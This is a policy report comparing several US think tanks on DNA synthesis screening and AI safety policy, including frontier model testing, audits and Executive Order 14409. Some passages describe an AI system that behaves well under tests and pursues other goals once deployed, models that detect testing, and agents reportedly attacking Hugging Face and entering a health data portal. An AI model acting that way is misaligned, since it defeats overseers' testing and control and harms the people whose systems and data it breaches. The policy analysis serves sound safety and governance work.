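Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online, so someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. Screening is meant to prevent this. The supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. AI makes screening more urgent because it could give more people the knowledge to build a biological weapon, or help them design a new harmful protein.

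In 2024 CAIP was the only organization listed as an endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, according to Green-Lowe. The bill, which did not pass, would have provided $5 million to develop ways for DNA suppliers to check their customers. Green-Lowe thought it fairly uncontroversial and was dismayed that nobody else had endorsed it, since Congress could take the silence to mean that experts weren't worried.

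Two years later, in early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a much stronger proposal, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening compulsory. It had far more support, and Cotton's office listed several DNA companies among its endorsers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum to national security concerns in both parties, recent biosecurity incidents and the industry's own support for legal requirements. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with firms that avoid the cost.

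On 4 June 2026, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation, which Fortune (2026) named as the organizers, published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with DNA manufacturers, biologists and former national security officials. The organizers worked to include people who disagree about AI, and one signer was Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence on how much AI currently contributes to biological threats is mixed, and states that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

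Alec Stapp signed for IFP and Zachary Graves for the Foundation for American Innovation. Daniel Correa, who sits on IFP's board, did not sign, and the list includes nobody from FAS, CSET or Horizon. But FAS staff had already welcomed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) praised a section giving the White House 90 days to review how the government oversees biological risks, but did not discuss the screening requirement.

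The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), published later in June, helps explain that emphasis. Its author, Sam Weiss Evans, calls sequence screening a "narrow" slice of the problem and argues for a new federal biosecurity agency. With such an agency, Evans says, the country could have introduced screening in 18 months instead of spending two decades on it. FAS staff thus support the bill, but mainly as a step towards a larger reform. Evans does not say whether this was why FAS's name was missing from the June letter.

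Congress has not yet made screening mandatory. In July 2026 the House passed a weaker bill and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give NIST $5 million a year to work on screening standards, according to BillTrack50. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* stresses that these standards would be voluntary. On 31 August, House members introduced a bill on DNA synthesis security, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

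The White House acted first, issuing a policy on 5 November that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. A future president could also revise it. The organization wants Congress to merge the Cotton–Klobuchar bill with the August House bill and pass the result early in 2027.

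### Which requests unite the groups

NIST's AI work is the only subject on which FAS, IFP and CAIP have all signed the same letter. They requested research, testing and voluntary standards, which is also why so many technology companies could join them. On other subjects, FAS has worked with civil liberties groups on government transparency, while IFP's staff have worked with national security specialists on chips.

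FAS and IFP have come closest to backing the same binding rule on DNA screening, though that rule would apply to DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. None of the eleven letters contained a request for Congress to mandate audits of frontier AI, CAIP's main goal.

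## How their approaches to AI safety differ

FAS and CAIP both took seriously the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. CAIP concentrated on such catastrophic risks and wanted binding laws to prevent them. FAS treats loss of control as one danger among many, and mostly recommends that the government learn to measure AI, guard against misuse and recover when something goes wrong. IFP's recommendations resemble FAS's. CSET mainly supplies evidence, and Horizon says its fellowship has no policy goals.

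### FAS's project with the Future of Life Institute

FAS's fullest account of AI risk comes from an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025) lists a $1.5 million grant for the work. This total may include the $750,000 recorded for 2024. FAS held six roundtables, on nuclear command, biosecurity, cybersecurity, military AI, artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) and the links among them. More than 300 people attended the workshops. The first workshop memo appeared in June 2025, according to FAS's *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project*.

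The project ended in May 2026 with the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*. Yong-Bee Lim, FAS's associate director of global risk, led the work, and Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab advised. A note at the front distinguishes the authors' views from those of the funders and participants, but not from those of FAS. Since FAS staff led the project and FAS's chief executive promoted the report, it can fairly count as FAS's own position.

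Lim's team describes three views of AI. People who see it as a "mirage" think today's systems are overhyped. Others see a "normal technology", powerful but manageable, which will spread through institutions as electricity did. A third group expects "autonomous power", meaning systems that could surpass people and escape their control. The team doesn't choose between these views, though most of its analysis draws on the second and third. It looks for policies that would still be useful if its expectations were wrong. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, sounded more urgent in the launch announcement from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), warning that the window for sensible guardrails was "closing quickly".

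The report uses a formula from national security: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. A threat is someone with the intent and ability to cause harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets them do it, and the consequence is the resulting damage. Because the terms are multiplied, reducing any one reduces the risk. Polio vaccination, for example, made populations much less vulnerable without eliminating the virus.

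Cyberattacks show how this works with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short companion to the report, goes through the three terms:

- **Threat:** Criminals and hostile states already want to break into computer systems. AI makes them more capable by speeding up the search for weak points and the writing of code to exploit them.
- **Vulnerability:** Essential services depend on complex digital systems, and their staff can fall for deceptive messages. AI can tailor such messages to thousands of people at once.
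- **Consequence:** A power failure can disrupt communications, the economy and military readiness. If a government cannot tell who attacked, it may retaliate against the wrong country.

Each term suggests a different remedy. Developers can hold back the most dangerous capabilities or give defenders access to them first. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Hospitals and utilities can keep backups and practise recovering from an attack.

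Lim's team warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, because attackers adapt to defenses and the three terms affect one another. The formula fits loss of control particularly badly. Developers train AI systems on measurable goals that only approximate what people want. A capable system might learn to behave well during tests and then pursue something else once it has access to tools and accounts. The weakness in training or oversight would then have produced the attacker. The team compares such a system to a disloyal employee with valid credentials, and recommends research on containment and emergency shutdown as well as tests for deception.

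### Existing risks and present harms

In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (August 2026), Angela Kellett argues that AI mainly changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of risks that already exist. Kellett started out in nuclear nonproliferation and works on FAS's communications staff. The piece is a personal essay, but it agrees with *Converging Risks*, in which Lim's team finds that AI is not currently creating entirely new categories of harm.

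This approach lets FAS draw on decades of experience with nuclear and biological weapons. Many of the measures it suggests would also be worth having even if fears about AI proved exaggerated. Better public health surveillance, for example, helps against natural outbreaks too. But there is no comparable experience with software that acts against its makers' wishes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and how another entered the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. The usual version of the threat formula assumes that a human attacker supplies the intent, but on this account none did. FAS wrote that such scenarios had begun to look "considerably less hypothetical".

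FAS also publishes work on ordinary, present-day harms. In *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026), an FAS Day One memo, Jon Peha looks at software that drafts police reports. Some vendors claim it cuts report-writing time by 80% to 90%. But an inaccurate report could lead to charges against an innocent person, and most of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies cannot evaluate the products themselves. Peha wants the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, to run a research and evaluation programme and share the results. Each agency would still decide whether to use the software.

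Peha made that proposal, but FAS has raised similar concerns in its own name. In summer 2025, FAS responded to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which proposed removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. FAS objected that bias in AI is measurable and can harm people in healthcare, housing and hiring. It also criticized the plan's attempt to discourage state AI laws, but welcomed its support for research into how AI systems work internally and for a larger role for CAISI in national security.

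### The other four groups

IFP puts more emphasis on the order in which technologies arrive. Its 2025 collection *The Launch Sequence* proposes AI projects that would speed up science and strengthen security. One essay suggests using AI to rewrite widely used open-source software in a programming language that prevents many common security flaws, before attackers have equally good tools. Lim's team recommends much the same strategy under the heading of shifting the balance towards defense. IFP's support for chip export controls also concerns timing, since the controls are meant to slow China's progress.

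IFP has also studied what happens when AI does more of the work of developing AI, which could speed up progress and leave governments less time to respond. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* lists 23 measures in seven areas. IFP wants Congress to pass laws that require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, require incident reporting, and protect whistleblowers. IFP therefore supports binding law on frontier AI, at least on disclosure. Lim's team likewise wants the government to track how much AI research has been automated, as an early warning.

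CSET's influence comes mainly through its research, and FAS's citations are modest evidence of that influence. *Converging Risks* cites a May 2026 CSET paper by Andrew Lohn on describing uncertainty about AI risk without assigning probabilities. It also cites an essay from Helen Toner's personal newsletter, in which she calls the term "AGI" almost useless. Lim's team proposes that the government define more specific thresholds, such as the ability to work alone on long tasks.

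Horizon takes no side, so if one of its fellows helps draft an AI safety bill, the bill reflects the host's position.

CAIP had the most specific legislative programme. It campaigned for mandatory private audits of frontier models and for a federal office that could block their deployment. It also wrote a model bill for congressional offices to work from.

### Who should test a frontier model?

The groups differ more concretely on who should test a powerful model before release and what should happen if the results are bad.

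| Source | Who would test | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP | Private auditors, by law | Block deployment if necessary |
| FAS, *Converging Risks* | An expanded CAISI, possibly with a federally funded research center | Test models and develop standards |
| Clearinghouse memo published by FAS | Accredited private auditors | Oversee the auditors and assign them to audits |
| Executive Order 14409 memo published by FAS | Federally funded research centers | Decide whether a model needs special handling |
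| IFP | CAISI, with a larger budget | Advise officials and companies |
| CSET | No single institutional proposal; Toner has backed third-party audits | Support an auditing system |
| Horizon | No position | No position |

*Converging Risks* recommends that CAISI test models quickly and independently, and that developers have written plans stating which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. Lim's team also says that developers should consider releasing a model in stages if it would help attackers, and that governments should plan how to use shutdown mechanisms if they lose control of a system. The team does not recommend a federal veto over releases or specify which test results should trigger government action.

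The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses a different problem. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that AI companies either evaluate their own models or choose the firms that do. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it. Under their plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and pay for audits with industry fees. It would also assign auditors to models, so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. However, the fee scheme is opt-in, so a developer could presumably stay out unless another law required audits.

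Another FAS memo, *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, proposes improvements to a system the Trump administration created in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review based on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate a sufficiently powerful model a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to selected "trusted partners". A worrying test result can therefore delay a release, but only if the developer cooperates.

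The memo's main objection is that the NSA both helps write the tests and decides which models meet the threshold. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report whether a model exceeds the threshold. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year. The centers would be largely independent of AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work, but less independent of the government because they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

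IFP wants CAISI to have a larger budget and to advise senior officials and AI companies directly, though this advisory role would not let it overrule companies. Toner of CSET, who was not necessarily speaking for the center, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that Congress could support a rigorous system of third-party audits.

Neither testing memo is an FAS position, but FAS staff sometimes take up ideas that first appeared in memos. Joe O'Brien's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by FAS, proposed an enlarged "CAISI+" costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus setup costs. A year later, Lim's team named CAISI+ as one way to carry out its own recommendation for more testing capacity. The team also suggested a federally funded research center, as Oliver Stephenson of FAS and David Jacobs already had in *A National AI Laboratory to Support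 the Administration’s AI Agenda*, also published by FAS.

CAIP's approach is thus closer to the work FAS publishes than it first appears. CAIP and the clearinghouse memo both rely on private auditors under federal supervision. They differ over whether developers must take part, and CAIP also wanted the government to be able to stop a release. Supervised auditing has since reached Congress in a draft bill, described in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, under which CAISI would license and oversee independent organizations that audit models.

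### Incremental measures or binding law

The best argument for FAS's broad approach is that nobody knows how AI will develop. Lim's team borrows the "Swiss cheese" model from safety research, in which every safeguard has holes and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. Several imperfect layers are safer than one rule that might target the wrong problem. A government office also can't sensibly block a model until it can test one. Many current tests are precise but don't measure what matters for policy, and some models can detect when they are being tested. If the law set a pass mark based on such tests, it might block a harmless model and allow a dangerous one.

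CAIP's staff argued that work of this kind avoids the laws that would matter most. More money for NIST attracts wide support partly because it places almost no burden on developers. A rule that could stop a company from releasing its best model would meet far more resistance, but it would also apply when the company had the strongest reason to ignore a warning. The memo on Executive Order 14409 supports this point, perhaps unintentionally, by warning that developers may decline to join a voluntary system, leaving the government unable to test the models that worry it most.

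Supporters of incremental work can reply that a strict law is useless if it never passes, and CAIP's lobbying did not produce one. California and New York have enacted narrower laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier developers. Lim's team values these laws as sources of evidence but does not treat them as final models for federal law.

But modest requests often fail too, as the 2024 bills to authorize the AI Safety Institute did despite industry support. The political advantage of asking for less is smaller than it seems. A better argument for incremental work is that it prepares for mandatory audits, which would need reliable tests, trained staff and independent auditors. It makes sense to build these first, but that does not justify leaving binding rules off the agenda.
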